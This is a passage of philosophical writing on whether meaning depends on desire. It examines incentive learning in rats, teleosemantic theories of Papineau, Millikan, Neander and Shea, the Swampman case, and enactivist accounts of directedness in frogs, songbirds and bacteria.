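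They attribute this to how close an action is to the reward. In one of their experiments, sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Straight after the session, half of the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sugar. The next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the other rats did, but the first action no less. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after being ill performed the first action less too. Closeness to the reward may explain why the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats worked less for a food that had made them ill, even though they had not tasted it again. His equipment had no flap, so the lever was closer to the food.

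The most striking exception comes from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, in which Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a certain metal lever appeared, a solution three times as salty as seawater would flow into their mouths. The rats found the solution disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever. After at least fifty pairings, the researchers gave them injections that made their bodies react as if they were short of sodium, a state they had never been in before. The next day, the lever appeared without the salt. The rats went straight up to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, even though they had never liked the taste of salt that strong.

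The two results are compatible. The rats in the salt experiment were approaching a signal, and pressing had never earned them anything, whereas incentive learning concerns actions that an animal has learned to perform to get something. But the salt experiment shows that a bodily need can make an animal seek the right thing at once, as long as it knows where that thing is likely to appear. Salt may also be a special case because it has one distinctive taste, so evolution could link a lack of sodium to that taste directly. Food comes in too many forms for that, and a rat may have to learn for itself which foods are worth having when it is hungry.

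### What is there at birth

Philosophers disagree about whether hunger is a desire. Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, argues that it is a basic drive instead, partly because incentive learning shows that drives and desires influence action in different ways. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, holds that hunger is a desire to eat and that it doesn't derive from any other desire.

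The experiments seem to favour Butlin, since hunger alone did not make the rats work harder for a food they had eaten only when full. But Matthen can plausibly reply that the rats might have wanted to eat all along and not known that this food was worth more when they were hungry. On that reading, they gained a belief rather than the desire to eat. The rats were also adults that had been eating for months, so the results cannot show that hunger has no object in a newborn. They do show that a desire for a *particular* food, of the kind that guides planned action, can depend on experience.

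This matters for the idea that babies are born with a desire for milk. A baby may need only a state of hunger that makes milk rewarding and an ability to learn from reward. The lecture notes *An Interface Problem* quote Dickinson and Balleine, who say that learning frees an animal's planned actions from "the tyranny of primary motivation". Learning would also allow a baby to want milk without being born with a representation of it.

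Müller could answer that the rats already perceived the lever and tasted the food, and that perceiving is an intentional state. So the experiments aren't a clear counterexample to step 5, but they do count against the stronger view that a desire for a particular thing has to be there from the beginning. The rats started with a body for which food was rewarding in one state and salt in another, and natural selection is the obvious explanation for that.

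## Desire and biological function in teleosemantic theories

A rat that is short of sodium seeks salt because, in the past, animals that did so were more likely to survive and breed. Teleosemantic theories explain content by histories of this kind. On these theories, what a brain state is about depends on its biological function, which is whatever such states did in the past that led natural selection, or something like it, to preserve them. The philosopher David Papineau developed a version that starts with desire. It is probably the fullest account of how desire could give other mental states their content, so it is a good test of Müller's suggestion.

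### What something is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau explains the difference by history. An item's purpose is to do something if the item exists now because past selection favoured items that did it. People have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the noise made no difference. This definition does not require anyone to have intended anything, so it does not assume the intentional states that a theory of content has to explain.

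An item can have a function it cannot perform. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that a pineal gland too damaged to release the hormone melatonin still has the function of releasing it. An item can also have a function it hardly ever performs. Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics* (2016) that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, even though that is their function.

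Both points help to explain error, which is hard to explain with a causal theory. A bird's alarm state can be about hawks even if the bird usually flees from shadows, because fleeing from shadows never helped birds survive.

### Desires first

According to Papineau, a desire is for the effect that selection favoured it for producing. Eating a cherry has many effects, but a liking for sweet fruit survived because it got the agent's ancestors fed. Those ancestors did not benefit from eating glass, so the agent's desire is not for glass beads.

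Papineau cannot begin with beliefs because, as he explains in *Is Representation Rife?*, beliefs have no results of their own. An agent that believes there is a cherry on its left will reach left if it wants a cherry, but leave the cherry alone if it wants to save it for a friend. The belief's function is to fit the agent's actions to its surroundings so that the agent gets whatever it wants, not to produce either of these results. The belief is therefore true in the circumstances where the actions it prompts will fulfil the agent's desires. This is the first principle of success semantics again, but selection now determines what would fulfil the desires, so only the content of beliefs remains to be explained.

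Papineau gives desire priority over belief only in the sense that beliefs have the purpose of helping to fulfil desires, whereas desires do not normally have the purpose of producing true beliefs. Desires cannot achieve anything without beliefs, and he expects the two to develop together.

Papineau argues that not every desire is a desire for descendants, even though selection favours whatever leads to them. Our ancestors could rarely have worked out how to leave as many descendants as possible, so selection gave them easier goals, such as food, warmth and sex, and pursuing these usually had that result. People who learn that eating more chocolate won't help them reproduce still want chocolate.

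This explains why nearer goals are useful, but the desire for sex also exists because it led to conception and healthy children, so these too seem to be among its functions. To choose between them, Papineau borrows an idea from the philosopher Karen Neander, who asks what would count as a breakdown. If no oxygen reaches the muscles, the lungs may be working and the heart may have failed. If no oxygen gets into the blood, the lungs have failed, so putting oxygen into the blood is the function specific to lungs. Similarly, a lack of children may be due to infertility, but Papineau argues that a lack of sexual activity shows that the desire is not performing its function. The desire is therefore for sex and not for children.

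This test is too simple. A hungry man who looks in the wrong cupboard gets no food, but the fault is in his belief, not his hunger. Papineau could say that a desire's specific function is the result it produces when the beliefs it works with are true, but he wanted to derive the truth conditions of beliefs from desires. He would have to work out the functions of beliefs and desires together, as biologists do with hearts and lungs, by looking at past occasions when the whole system worked. That seems possible, because what happened on those occasions is a matter of fact. But then desire comes first in a weaker sense than the phrase "desires first" suggests.

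### A soldier who thinks he is safe

Some beliefs may be useful because they are false. Natural selection might have given people a tendency to believe, just before a fight, that they won't get hurt, because those who believe this don't flinch. The belief would then be useful even when the person is about to be injured. If a belief's truth condition is whatever condition it is supposed to occur in, the belief that one won't get hurt would be true for many people who do get hurt. Papineau credits this objection to the philosopher Ned Block.

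Papineau answers with Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unhurt than win the battle. Someone convinces Cuthbert that he will be safe, so he fights and is wounded. The belief stopped him flinching, but it would have got him what he most wanted only if it had been true. Papineau concludes that the belief has two purposes. Like every belief, it has the normal purpose of guiding actions so that they fulfil desires, which requires truth. It also has the special purpose of getting Cuthbert to fight, which does not require truth. Only the normal purpose determines the belief's content.

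In 2016 he gave a similar answer about people who overrate their social standing. Overrating it may make them more enterprising, but someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 will still get the money only if her belief that she is popular is true.

The answer is convincing, and it depends on desire. If reproductive success were the only measure of whether a belief had fulfilled its function, Cuthbert's would have done so while he lay wounded. It counts as a mistake because he wanted something that reproductive success does not require.

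### Selection within one lifetime

Some desires, such as a desire for the latest telephone, are not inherited. Papineau therefore holds that selection also takes place when an individual learns, so beliefs and desires can acquire new contents within a lifetime. For example, a pigeon may press a bar because earlier presses brought food. The function of the pressing is then to get food, although the pigeon was not born pressing bars. Likewise, if learning preserves a desire because of a result it produced, the desire is for that result, and a belief that learning preserves because it occurred in the right circumstances is about those circumstances.

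Papineau imagines a woman who keeps feeling drawn to a certain spot in a park and doesn't know whether she goes for the flowers, the quiet or something else. Everyday psychology may not settle the question, but on his theory she wants whichever effect of her earlier visits has kept the desire going. This is plausible if one effect alone sustained the desire. If the flowers and the quiet both contributed, her history leaves the question almost as open as everyday psychology does.

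Papineau nevertheless rejects the view that a desire is simply for whatever reinforces behaviour. He has often satisfied a desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, yet he has no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. This doesn't quite refute Whyte, who required only that the desire be more likely to cause the same action when it returns, since Papineau presumably does go back to that shop when he next wants chocolate.

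Papineau's view makes it harder for Müller to defend step 5, his premise that acquiring meaning requires prior intentional states, by making an exception for evolution alone. If Papineau is right, both learning and evolution can produce content because they preserve what worked.

### Monkeys and frogs

A theory can explain a state's content by what leads to the state or by what the state leads to. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls these conditions of information and conditions of use, respectively. Papineau's theory relies entirely on use. Ruth Millikan, the main developer of teleosemantics, also relies mostly on use, but she gives desire no special place.

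Vervet monkeys in Kenya have three alarm calls. They run into trees when they hear the call for leopards, look up at the call for eagles, and look down at the call for snakes. Suppose clouds and aeroplanes set off most eagle calls. Papineau argues that the call still means "eagle", because looking up helps a monkey only when there is an eagle. The same holds for a brain state that passes from one monkey's visual system to the system that controls its movements. In general, a signal represents the condition in which the response to it will achieve what the response is for. The monkeys presumably want to stay alive, but what they want isn't part of this rule.

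Millikan calls the system that sends a signal its producer and the system that responds to it its consumer. Selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. She holds that a signal is about whatever it had to correspond to for the consumer to succeed on the past occasions when such success helped to keep consumers of that kind in existence. When a honeybee dances, for example, other bees use the direction and length of part of the dance to determine which way to fly and how far. They find nectar only if there is some at the corresponding place, so the dance is about nectar at that place.

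The frog is a more disputed example. A signal in its brain makes it dart out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Selection favoured this response because it fed frogs, which it did only when the moving thing was food. Millikan therefore holds that the signal means there is frog food at a certain place.

Neander focuses on the system that produces a perceptual state, and holds that the state represents what that system has the function of responding to. A frog's eyes and brain react to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So on her view the frog's perceptual state means only that something small, dark and moving is there. This content fits scientific explanations of vision, in which an animal must detect an object's visible features before it can detect anything else about it. It also allows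 for error, as when a frog with damage to part of its brain attacks an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

Neander's theory also has an answer to the problem of near and distant causes. The frog's visual system responds to light on the retina as a means of responding to the moving thing, not the other way round, so the signal is about the moving thing rather than the light.

Papineau has changed his mind about the frog, for reasons that bear on the role of desire. Catching a fly leads to swallowing it, digesting it and eventually having offspring. If the frog had a desire to catch flies, that desire would settle which of these results mattered. But frogs don't seem to have desires of this kind. Separate channels of information guide them in catching prey, avoiding obstacles and jumping away from looming threats. Brain damage can disrupt one of these abilities and spare the others, which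 suggests that no common system weighs up what the frog wants.

In 1998 Papineau concluded that only desires can pick out one result from such a series, which left the frog's signal without a definite content. He withdrew this claim in *Is Representation Rife?*, arguing that the prey-catching system has the specific function of catching flies, because it is not at fault if the frog then fails to swallow them. He still thought the signal would mean "fly" to the prey-catching system and "stomach-filler" to the larger system that also swallows. By 2016 he held that the signal belongs only to the prey-catching system, so it means only "flying insect".

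| | What determines the content | The frog's signal means | Is snapping at a speck of dirt a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What the consumer needs in order to do its job | Frog food is there | Yes |
| Papineau in 2016 | What makes the response achieve the specific function of the system it belongs to | A flying insect is there | Yes |
| Neander | What the producer has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving is there | No |

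Papineau's theory of belief and desire thus became one case of a more general theory. Desires are consumers with specific functions, but some consumers, such as the frog's prey-catching system, are not desires.

Nicholas Shea's theory combines use and information. It holds that a system represents things when it meets three conditions. The system produces some outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances; natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome; and the system's inner states stand in a useful relation to the surroundings, such as occurring when a particular state of affairs is more likely. Suppose an eagle is near on 2 of every 100 occasions when the vervet's "eagle" state occurs, and at 1 in 1,000 other moments. The state is usually wrong, but an eagle is twenty times as likely to be near when it occurs, so it carries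 information about eagles in Shea's sense. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that the theory also applies readily to artificial systems, because the functions it relies on need not come from biological evolution.

Shea brought in information because of a worry about circularity. People explain someone's success by her true beliefs, for example by saying that she got a beer because she was right that there was one in the fridge. But if a belief's truth condition is whatever makes actions succeed, this seems to explain success by success. In *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, Artiga compares such an explanation to saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", though he thinks the standard theory can meet the objection. Part of the answer is surely that the beer in the fridge helps to explain why she got one, and would do so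 however the belief had acquired its content. We use the belief's history to identify which circumstance to look for.

### Red sunrises

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a problem for any theory that relies on useful effects. The kimu are simple creatures, and predators called snorf hunt them in the valley at dawn. A mutation enables some kimu to detect red things and enjoy seeing them. Each morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise, and the mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf. Pietroski thinks the kimu obviously see red and want to see it. According to Millikan's theory, however, their inner state represents a place free of snorf, although a kimu might never have met a snorf and would happily join a crowd of them to look at a red flag.

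Millikan accepts this result. Papineau points out that the story leaves out what else the kimu uses the state for. If the state only triggers hill-climbing, he sees nothing odd in saying that it represents safety. If the kimu can also use it to find apples or avoid blood, the state has to represent whatever makes all these activities succeed, which is probably redness.

His test for desires suggests another answer. If the kimu have a genuine desire that brings them to red things, it has done its job once they get there, even if there are snorf around the flag. By that test the desire is for red things, even though it spread because it kept the kimu away from snorf. So a creature's desires can be for something other than the benefit that explains why it has them. Pietroski thought teleosemantics could not allow this, and being able to allow it is one of the better reasons for giving desire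 a special place in the theory.

### Where the content comes from

In Papineau's theory, selection determines what a desire is for, and the desire then helps to determine what beliefs are about. Content therefore comes not from desire itself but from a history in which some states survived because of the results they produced.

This history is not a computational property. Two machines could run the same program through the same steps even if selection had shaped one and chance had assembled the other. If teleosemantics is true, Müller is right that computation alone does not produce meaning, but the missing ingredient is the right kind of history rather than desire. The theory allows a system that computes to have such a history.

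Beliefs still seem to depend on desire, because a belief has no effect of its own for selection to favour. The frog's signal can have content without desire because it always prompts the same response, which selection can favour. If we say that the prey-catching system "wants" flies, we must also say that a heart wants to pump blood, and the claim that content requires desire then means only that content requires function.

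Some doubt that natural functions exist independently of how people look at things. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that the metal strip in a thermostat would seem to lose its function of measuring temperature if people used it for something else. Perhaps a function that comes from evolution is also only one among many. But using a dried heart as a paperweight doesn't change why animals have hearts. People could still dispute whether such a fact should settle what a brain state is about.

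*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different difficulty. It grants that biological functions don't presuppose any interpretation, but argues that teleosemantics explains what states are about only within a system that already has the right organisation, and leaves open how that organisation arises. This is a fair description of most of the literature, which has concentrated on frogs and monkeys that already have signals and responses. But the theory does include conditions for a first representation. Some state must vary with the surroundings, a response must depend on it, and selection must preserve the pair because the response suited the circumstances. None of this requires an earlier representation. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that such a history can aim a creature at something but cannot produce anything true or false.

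### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, talks and behaves as Davidson would. But he has no history of selection, so according to standard teleosemantics he has no beliefs or desires, and doesn't want a cherry even when he reaches for one.

Papineau used to accept this, on the grounds that a good theory may correct a few intuitions. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, he recalls that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swampman and eat him. Papineau thought it clearly would not. He could not explain this just by saying that Swampman might be conscious, because most people think cows are conscious and still eat them. The reason seems to be that Swampman has plans and relationships, which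 require beliefs and desires.

Papineau now says that imaginary cases don't count against teleosemantics. XYZ plays the same part as water on Putnam's imaginary Twin Earth, but nobody therefore rejects the discovery that water is H₂O. Teleosemantics likewise concerns the states that actually play the parts of belief and desire, and all of these have a history of selection. Papineau admits that the theory would be false if there were plenty of real Swampmen.

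This saves the theory but creates another problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Schulte objects that if Swampman could have intentional states, then having them cannot consist in having a history. This objection seems right. Papineau replies to such worries by comparing minds with watches. He argues that every real watch had a designer and that understanding how a watch works requires asking what its parts are for, so there is little point in insisting that a watch could exist without a designer. But the comparison only shows that history is a good guide to how things work, which doesn't mean that history makes them work. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, similarly requires every teleosemantic theory to explain both what makes a system intentional now and how it became so.

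Other philosophers avoid the problem by making functions depend less on the past. For Bence Nanay, a trait's function is roughly whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman could want a cherry from the start. Critics have attacked this notion of function, and *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) notes that the great majority of teleosemantic theories still rely on history.

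Swampman might not lack desires for long. If selection in individual learning is enough for content, he would begin to acquire them after a few meals, as learning preserved the states that had got him fed. He would then differ from Davidson mainly in his first days, which makes it easier to accept that he starts without desires. But it also seems odd to say that he wanted his hundredth cherry and not his first, when he reached for both in the same way.

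### Bacteria, plants and saliva

A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims away from light. Natural selection favoured this behaviour, and the direction it swims depends on an inner state that varies with the light's position. De Souza Filho explains in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality* that, according to standard teleosemantics, this is enough for the state to represent light. Critics argue that, by this standard, a dog's saliva would represent food. Tyler Burge objects that calling such states representations explains nothing more about the organism than a simpler description does.

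Millikan includes even the simplest cases. Shea requires a range of inputs, which excludes a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, but not one that also closes them when the light changes. De Souza Filho proposes that a system must also be able to register that something is the same while the stimulation from it varies, as people do when they see that an approaching car is not growing. This is a sensible criterion, and it does not involve desire.

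*Is Representation Rife?* considers the proposal that only the parts of a system with beliefs and desires represent anything. This would exclude paramecia and give every representation a definite content, because desires aim at definite results. It would also exclude frogs and the cells in the visual cortex that vision scientists describe as detecting edges. Papineau did not insist on this restriction, and his later theory doesn't need it, since it assigns the frog's signal a definite content without appealing to desire. An argument that content requires desire would have to show that desires add more than definiteness. *Para uma biosemântica deflacionária* (2026), by contrast, defends semantic content without representation.

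### Burying a telephone

Suppose John wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. None of his ancestors had this desire, and he has never had it before, so neither evolution nor learning can have favoured it for its results. A desire for sunny weather is also a problem for teleosemantic theories, even if it is common, because it has never caused sunny weather.

Defenders of teleosemantics reply that new things can get functions from the mechanisms that produce them. A chameleon on a branch may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever been. That colour still has the function of matching the branch, because selection favoured a mechanism that matches the animal to whatever is behind it. A bee can likewise dance a combination of distance and direction that no bee has danced before. Papineau doubts anyone before him had thought that old tables make good toothpicks, but the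 thought has a content because it combines familiar concepts in a familiar way. John's desire could get its satisfaction condition from his concepts of burying, telephones and magnolias, which he acquired by learning.

The idea is promising, though nobody has worked it out in detail, and concepts such as democracy or quarks are harder to explain. Quarks are everywhere, so no creature has ever benefited from responding to them in particular.

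But the reply also reverses the order of explanation for most human desires. John's desire is about a telephone because it contains his concept of a telephone, and that concept is the kind of meaningful symbol that desire was supposed to explain. Only desires that selection or learning favoured directly, such as a baby's desire for milk, can explain how symbols first get their meaning. The desire to learn Chinese, which Müller attributes to the man in the room, depends on symbols that already have meaning.

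## Directedness without content in living things

Meaning could plausibly start with a baby's desire for milk, but that desire seems to have content already. Enactivists explain minds by what living things do in their surroundings, and some think that a newborn, a frog or even a bacterium can be directed at something before it has any content.

If being aimed at milk is an intentional state without content, a baby can be born without any meanings and still have the prior intentional state that step 5 of Müller's argument requires. His proposal would then have the advantage over computationalism that it has so far seemed to lack.

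### Failing and being false

In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Hutto and Myin start from what they call the hard problem of content, which is to explain how anything in nature gets from covarying with something to representing the world as being a certain way. A tree's rings and its age covary, for example, but neither is true or false.

Teleosemantic theories add biological function. Hutto and Myin agree that function sets a standard, which a frog fails to meet when it snaps at a speck of dirt. But they deny that this standard is truth. A heart can also fail to perform its function without being false. They add that content isn't needed to explain the frog's success. It is enough that the things its eyes respond to were often flies in its ancestors' surroundings.

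Hutto and Myin keep teleosemantics' appeal to history but drop its claim that this history produces meaning. On their view, the frog targets flies, but nothing in the frog is true or false. They call this kind of directedness Ur-intentionality, from the German prefix for "original".

Mann and Pain (2021) defend Millikan's theory against this objection in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. Suppose a cell in the frog's brain misfires when there happens to be a fly in front of the frog, so the signal is correct by accident. Covariation cannot explain why it is correct, because a misfiring cell has no reliable connection with flies. Millikan's theory can, because it says there is something the signal is supposed to match, and Mann and Pain ask what more truth could require.

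Hutto and Myin also require a state with content to represent its object in a particular way. Mann and Pain discuss Fred, who doesn't know that his neighbour Sam Clemens is Mark Twain. Fred is barely moved when he reads that Twain has died, but upset when he hears that Clemens has died. Many philosophers conclude that his two beliefs differ in content because they present the man differently. Mann and Pain reply that Fred may have two mental files on one man. On this account, his beliefs are different states with the same truth condition, and a theory of content does not have to include ways of presenting things.

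They also suspect that the dispute is partly verbal, since both sides agree about what happens in the frog and disagree about whether to call its failure a falsehood. That seems right for the frog. It also means the charge of circularity fails whichever description we use, since neither assumes earlier content. But if Mann and Pain are right, we don't need a separate stage of directedness without content.

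### From catching flies to making claims

Hutto and Myin agree that people have beliefs that are true or false. They think such beliefs arose from shared practices, especially making claims. Someone who says there is a cherry on the left accepts a standard that doesn't depend on whether she is hungry or ever gets the cherry.

Social accounts of content have their own circularity problem, which Hutto and Satne (2015) tried to solve in *The natural origins of content*. Taking part in a social practice requires thinking, and thinking requires intentionality. If intentionality always requires content, social practices cannot be where content comes from. Ur-intentionality, or directedness without content, would remove the circularity because creatures could start the practices before they had thoughts with content.

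Rowlands (2015), in *Hard Problems of Intentionality*, objects that Hutto and Satne provide no way of getting from Ur-intentionality to content. This is the most serious gap in their proposal. *Towards Explanation of the Natural Origins of Content* suggests filling it with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work. According to Satne's (2016) summary in *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*, Tomasello's main idea is that an unusual tendency to cooperate, together with an ability to learn from others, played a critical part in producing thoughts with content.

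Suppose some early humans who forage together call out when they find cherries. A caller who often mistakes red pebbles for cherries wastes the others' time, and they stop coming. So far the call is only useful or useless. It could be false only if the others objected to the call itself, for example by correcting someone whose mistake inconvenienced nobody. People do this now, and children learn it from adults who already have beliefs. The first people to correct a call had no such teachers, and it is hard to see what they were correcting if they did not yet take the call to be about cherries.

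Critics have also turned the hard problem against Hutto and Myin. They ask why the habits of a group should be able to make a state true or false if covariation and function cannot do so for a frog's state. Hutto and Myin reply that they can draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences that their rivals leave out. That may turn out to be right, but so far the reply only identifies where to look for an answer.

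Awkwardly, the view also implies that a bird that pecks at a glass bead has wasted a peck but hasn't mistaken the bead for a cherry. This is still easier to accept than Davidson's view that the bird cannot want anything.

### How a young bird learns its song

O'Brien and Opie (2015), in *Behaviourism Redux*, think that contentless directedness repeats the failure of behaviourism, which tried to explain what animals do by their history of stimuli and responses. They think behaviourism failed because the stimuli present at any moment are too meagre to account for such varied and specific behaviour, and that an animal needs inner states that stand in for things around it. Natural selection may explain why some animals avoid traps, but it doesn't explain how an animal gets round the trap in front of it.

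Songbirds are a good test. A young bird hears an adult's song and may then go months without singing. It sings badly at first, but its song gradually comes to match the one it heard. A bird that loses its hearing before it starts practising never manages this. In a comment on Hutto and Myin's work, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson argued that the bird must have stored a representation of the adult's song and must compare it with what it hears itself sing.

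Myin answered that hearing the adult changes the bird's brain in a specific way, and that these changes affect how it later learns to sing. He thinks none of this requires the brain to store and retrieve content. Unlike older behaviourists, he allows inner changes that last for months and guide what the bird does. But the more he allows, the less he seems to disagree with Thomson. The bird adjusts its song until it matches something its brain has kept, and "inaccurate" is a natural word for a song that doesn't match yet. The case for explaining behaviour without content is much stronger for a frog's snap than for a bird learning its song.

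O'Brien and Opie favor the view that content depends on resemblance. On this view, light and dark patches on an X-ray image represent bone because they vary with its density, and O'Brien and Opie suggest that brain states represent things in a similar way. This would give the bird content without desire. But resemblance holds in both directions, and an X-ray image resembles a copy of itself more closely than it resembles any bone. Something else must make the image about the bone, and for a real X-ray that is how doctors use it.

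### What a bacterium needs

Other enactivists start with what it takes to stay alive. The philosopher Hans Jonas pointed out that an organism exists only as long as it keeps replacing the matter it is made of. He called this "needful freedom". An organism is free because it doesn't depend on any particular molecules, but it needs a constant supply of new ones.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described how a cell maintains itself. Its chemical reactions build a membrane, and the membrane holds together the molecules that the reactions need. They called this self-production autopoiesis. If the membrane breaks open, the contents drift apart and the reactions stop. Unlike a stone, a cell has to do something to stay in existence. It therefore needs things, and events can be good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching.

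Self-production may not be enough for directedness. Chemists have made tiny bubbles that build and repair their own membranes but do not adjust to their surroundings. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) therefore added a requirement called adaptivity. A system must also register whether its conditions are getting better or worse, and change what it does accordingly.

Bacteria meet this requirement. Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, describes how they find sugar:

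1. The cell swims by turning threads called flagella. When the flagella turn together, they act as a propeller and drive the cell forward.
2. As it swims, the cell registers whether the concentration of sugar is rising or falling.
3. If the concentration is rising, the cell keeps going in the same direction.
4. If it is falling, the flagella stop working together. The cell tumbles about and then sets off in a new direction at random.

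A bacterium that happens to swim away from sugar soon tumbles again, while one that swims toward it keeps going. Bacteria can therefore travel a long distance toward sugar without ever registering where it is.

Thompson argues that sucrose is food only in relation to the cell. The chemical structure of sucrose determines which molecules it can bind to, but more sucrose is better only because the cell uses it to keep itself going. Thompson calls this relation "sense-making" and regards it as the living source of intentionality.

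Thompson's critic Donn Welton objected that the sugar controls the bacterium as much as the bacterium controls anything. Thompson agrees that the influence runs both ways, but he argues that the cell can alter how its surroundings affect it, while the sugar does nothing comparable. He compares the cell to a bird gliding on the wind.

Swampman is less of a problem for this account than for teleosemantics, because whether a cell needs sugar depends on how it works now and not on its ancestors. A bacterium that formed by chance would need sugar from the start, and Swampman would need food.

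### Rust, flames and thermostats

Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, argue that the features enactivists point to are not special to living things. Water mixes with wine and not with oil, but nobody thinks that water is directed at wine. An enactivist might answer that water becomes something else when it mixes, while a bacterium remains a bacterium. But a metal bowl also reacts with only some substances, and it remains a bowl after it rusts. The enactivist might then reply that the bowl does nothing to preserve itself, but Abramova and Villalobos note that candle flames and stars sustain themselves through their own reactions. Enactivists must either accept that a flame is directed at something or explain why it isn't.

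Barandiaran and Moreno probably give the best explanation. They argue that an adaptive system needs a part that regulates the rest and is partly independent of it. A flame's heat draws up more wax, but the flame has no separate part that detects a shortage of wax and changes what the flame does. The bacterium has such a part, which controls whether it swims or tumbles. A thermostat also regulates, but it stays intact when it loses power.

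| | Breaks down without a constant supply of matter or energy | Has a part that registers conditions and changes what the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Rusting bowl | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes |

Abramova and Villalobos accept that, as far as anyone knows, only living things combine this kind of dependence with complex regulation, but they think the goals exist only for an observer. A pendulum returns to the centre from either side, and a medieval scientist might have said it was seeking the centre. A thirsty animal that walks to the kitchen and drinks is also returning to a stable state, though it is a far more complicated system. They argue that once we know how the animal works, its apparent purpose no more explains its behaviour than the sun's apparent motion round the Earth explains the length of a day.

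The comparison with the sun is unfair. Astronomy shows that the sun does not go round the Earth, but knowing how flagella work doesn't show that the bacterium has no need of sugar. It helps to explain how the bacterium meets that need. Abramova and Villalobos make a stronger point when they say that the line between living things and flames is partly a matter of choice. Someone has to explain why regulation and fragility together amount to being directed at something when neither does alone. The most plausible answer is that the cell's continued existence depends on whether its regulation works. That shows the cell has something at stake, but not yet that it is about anything.

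### Swimming toward saccharin

The philosopher Mark Bickhard tries to explain how self-maintenance can give rise to representation without language. He agrees that a flame maintains itself, but a bacterium can also switch between different ways of doing so, which he thinks makes error possible. Swimming on helps the cell only under certain conditions, such as when there is sugar ahead. If the cell swims toward saccharin, which doesn't feed it, those conditions don't hold, and Bickhard counts this as a primitive kind of error.

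The bacterium never detects its error, but more complex animals can detect theirs. A frog that sees a fly is ready to flick its tongue and eat, and it may also be ready to jump if a shadow passes over. For Bickhard, a state of this kind represents the situation as one in which a certain action would have a certain result. If the frog flicks its tongue and gets no fly, the result doesn't occur, and the frog can do something different. Bickhard thinks it matters that the animal itself can detect the error. A function that depends on evolutionary history doesn't provide this, because the frog has no access to that history.

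Bickhard's account resembles success semantics in making content depend on the conditions in which an action would succeed. But he measures success by what keeps the organism going, so he doesn't have to assume a desire that already has content, which gives him an answer to the charge of circularity. His account also offers a way to get from need to truth, which Rowlands found missing in Hutto and Satne, and its first steps don't require conversation.

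Survival is too narrow a measure, though. A salmon that swims upstream to breed soon dies, and it would be odd to call its journey an error. Bickhard could say the frog's state is wrong whenever the expected result doesn't come, whether or not this harms the frog. But he would then have to explain what makes a brain state an expectation of one result rather than another, and he could no longer appeal to the need to survive.

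### Does the bacterium want sugar?

In some ways the bacterium behaves as if it wanted sugar. It needs sugar, it keeps trying when conditions get worse, and it can fail. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe this possibility of success or failure as characteristic of intentional behaviour.

The bacterium has no beliefs that could combine with a desire to guide what it does, and it only swims or tumbles. There is also little reason to think that it feels a lack of sugar. Thompson himself, in *Could all life be sentient* (2025), distinguishes responding to a stimulus from being able to feel. He had already said in 2011 that a single cell makes sense of its surroundings but is not directed at objects in the full sense. The bacterium is better described as having a need and a built-in way of meeting it. Hunger in a newborn lies between this and the desires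 of an adult, because the baby can learn new ways to get fed.

A need also narrows down what a symbol is about less than a desire would have to. The cell's need distinguishes sugar from saccharin, since only sugar feeds the cell, but not sugar from the energy the cell gets from it or from other nutrients that would do as well. The cell's senses don't help, because they register only a change in concentration at its surface.

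Hutto and Myin see no difficulty here, because directedness without content doesn't require choosing a description of its target. This works quite well for the frog. The fly, the food and the small dark thing are one object, and the frog can be aimed at it without representing it in any of these ways. But sugar and energy are different things that occur together, so leaving out descriptions doesn't settle which of them the cell is aimed at.

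Once a creature's state is supposed to have content, we again have to choose how to describe what it is directed at. Mann and Pain discuss an example from Haugeland, in which birds avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds also avoid butterflies with an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, although these are generally safe to eat. Haugeland argued that nothing in the birds' biology makes this a case of mistaking stripes for yellow, since every normal bird reacts to both. Because the birds need to avoid poison, rejecting a safe striped butterfly is in one sense a mistake, but about poison rather than colour. Similarly, a creature that lives on cherries is directed at what feeds it, and something else would have to make its first symbol mean "cherry" rather than "food".

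## Learning a meaning without starting from one

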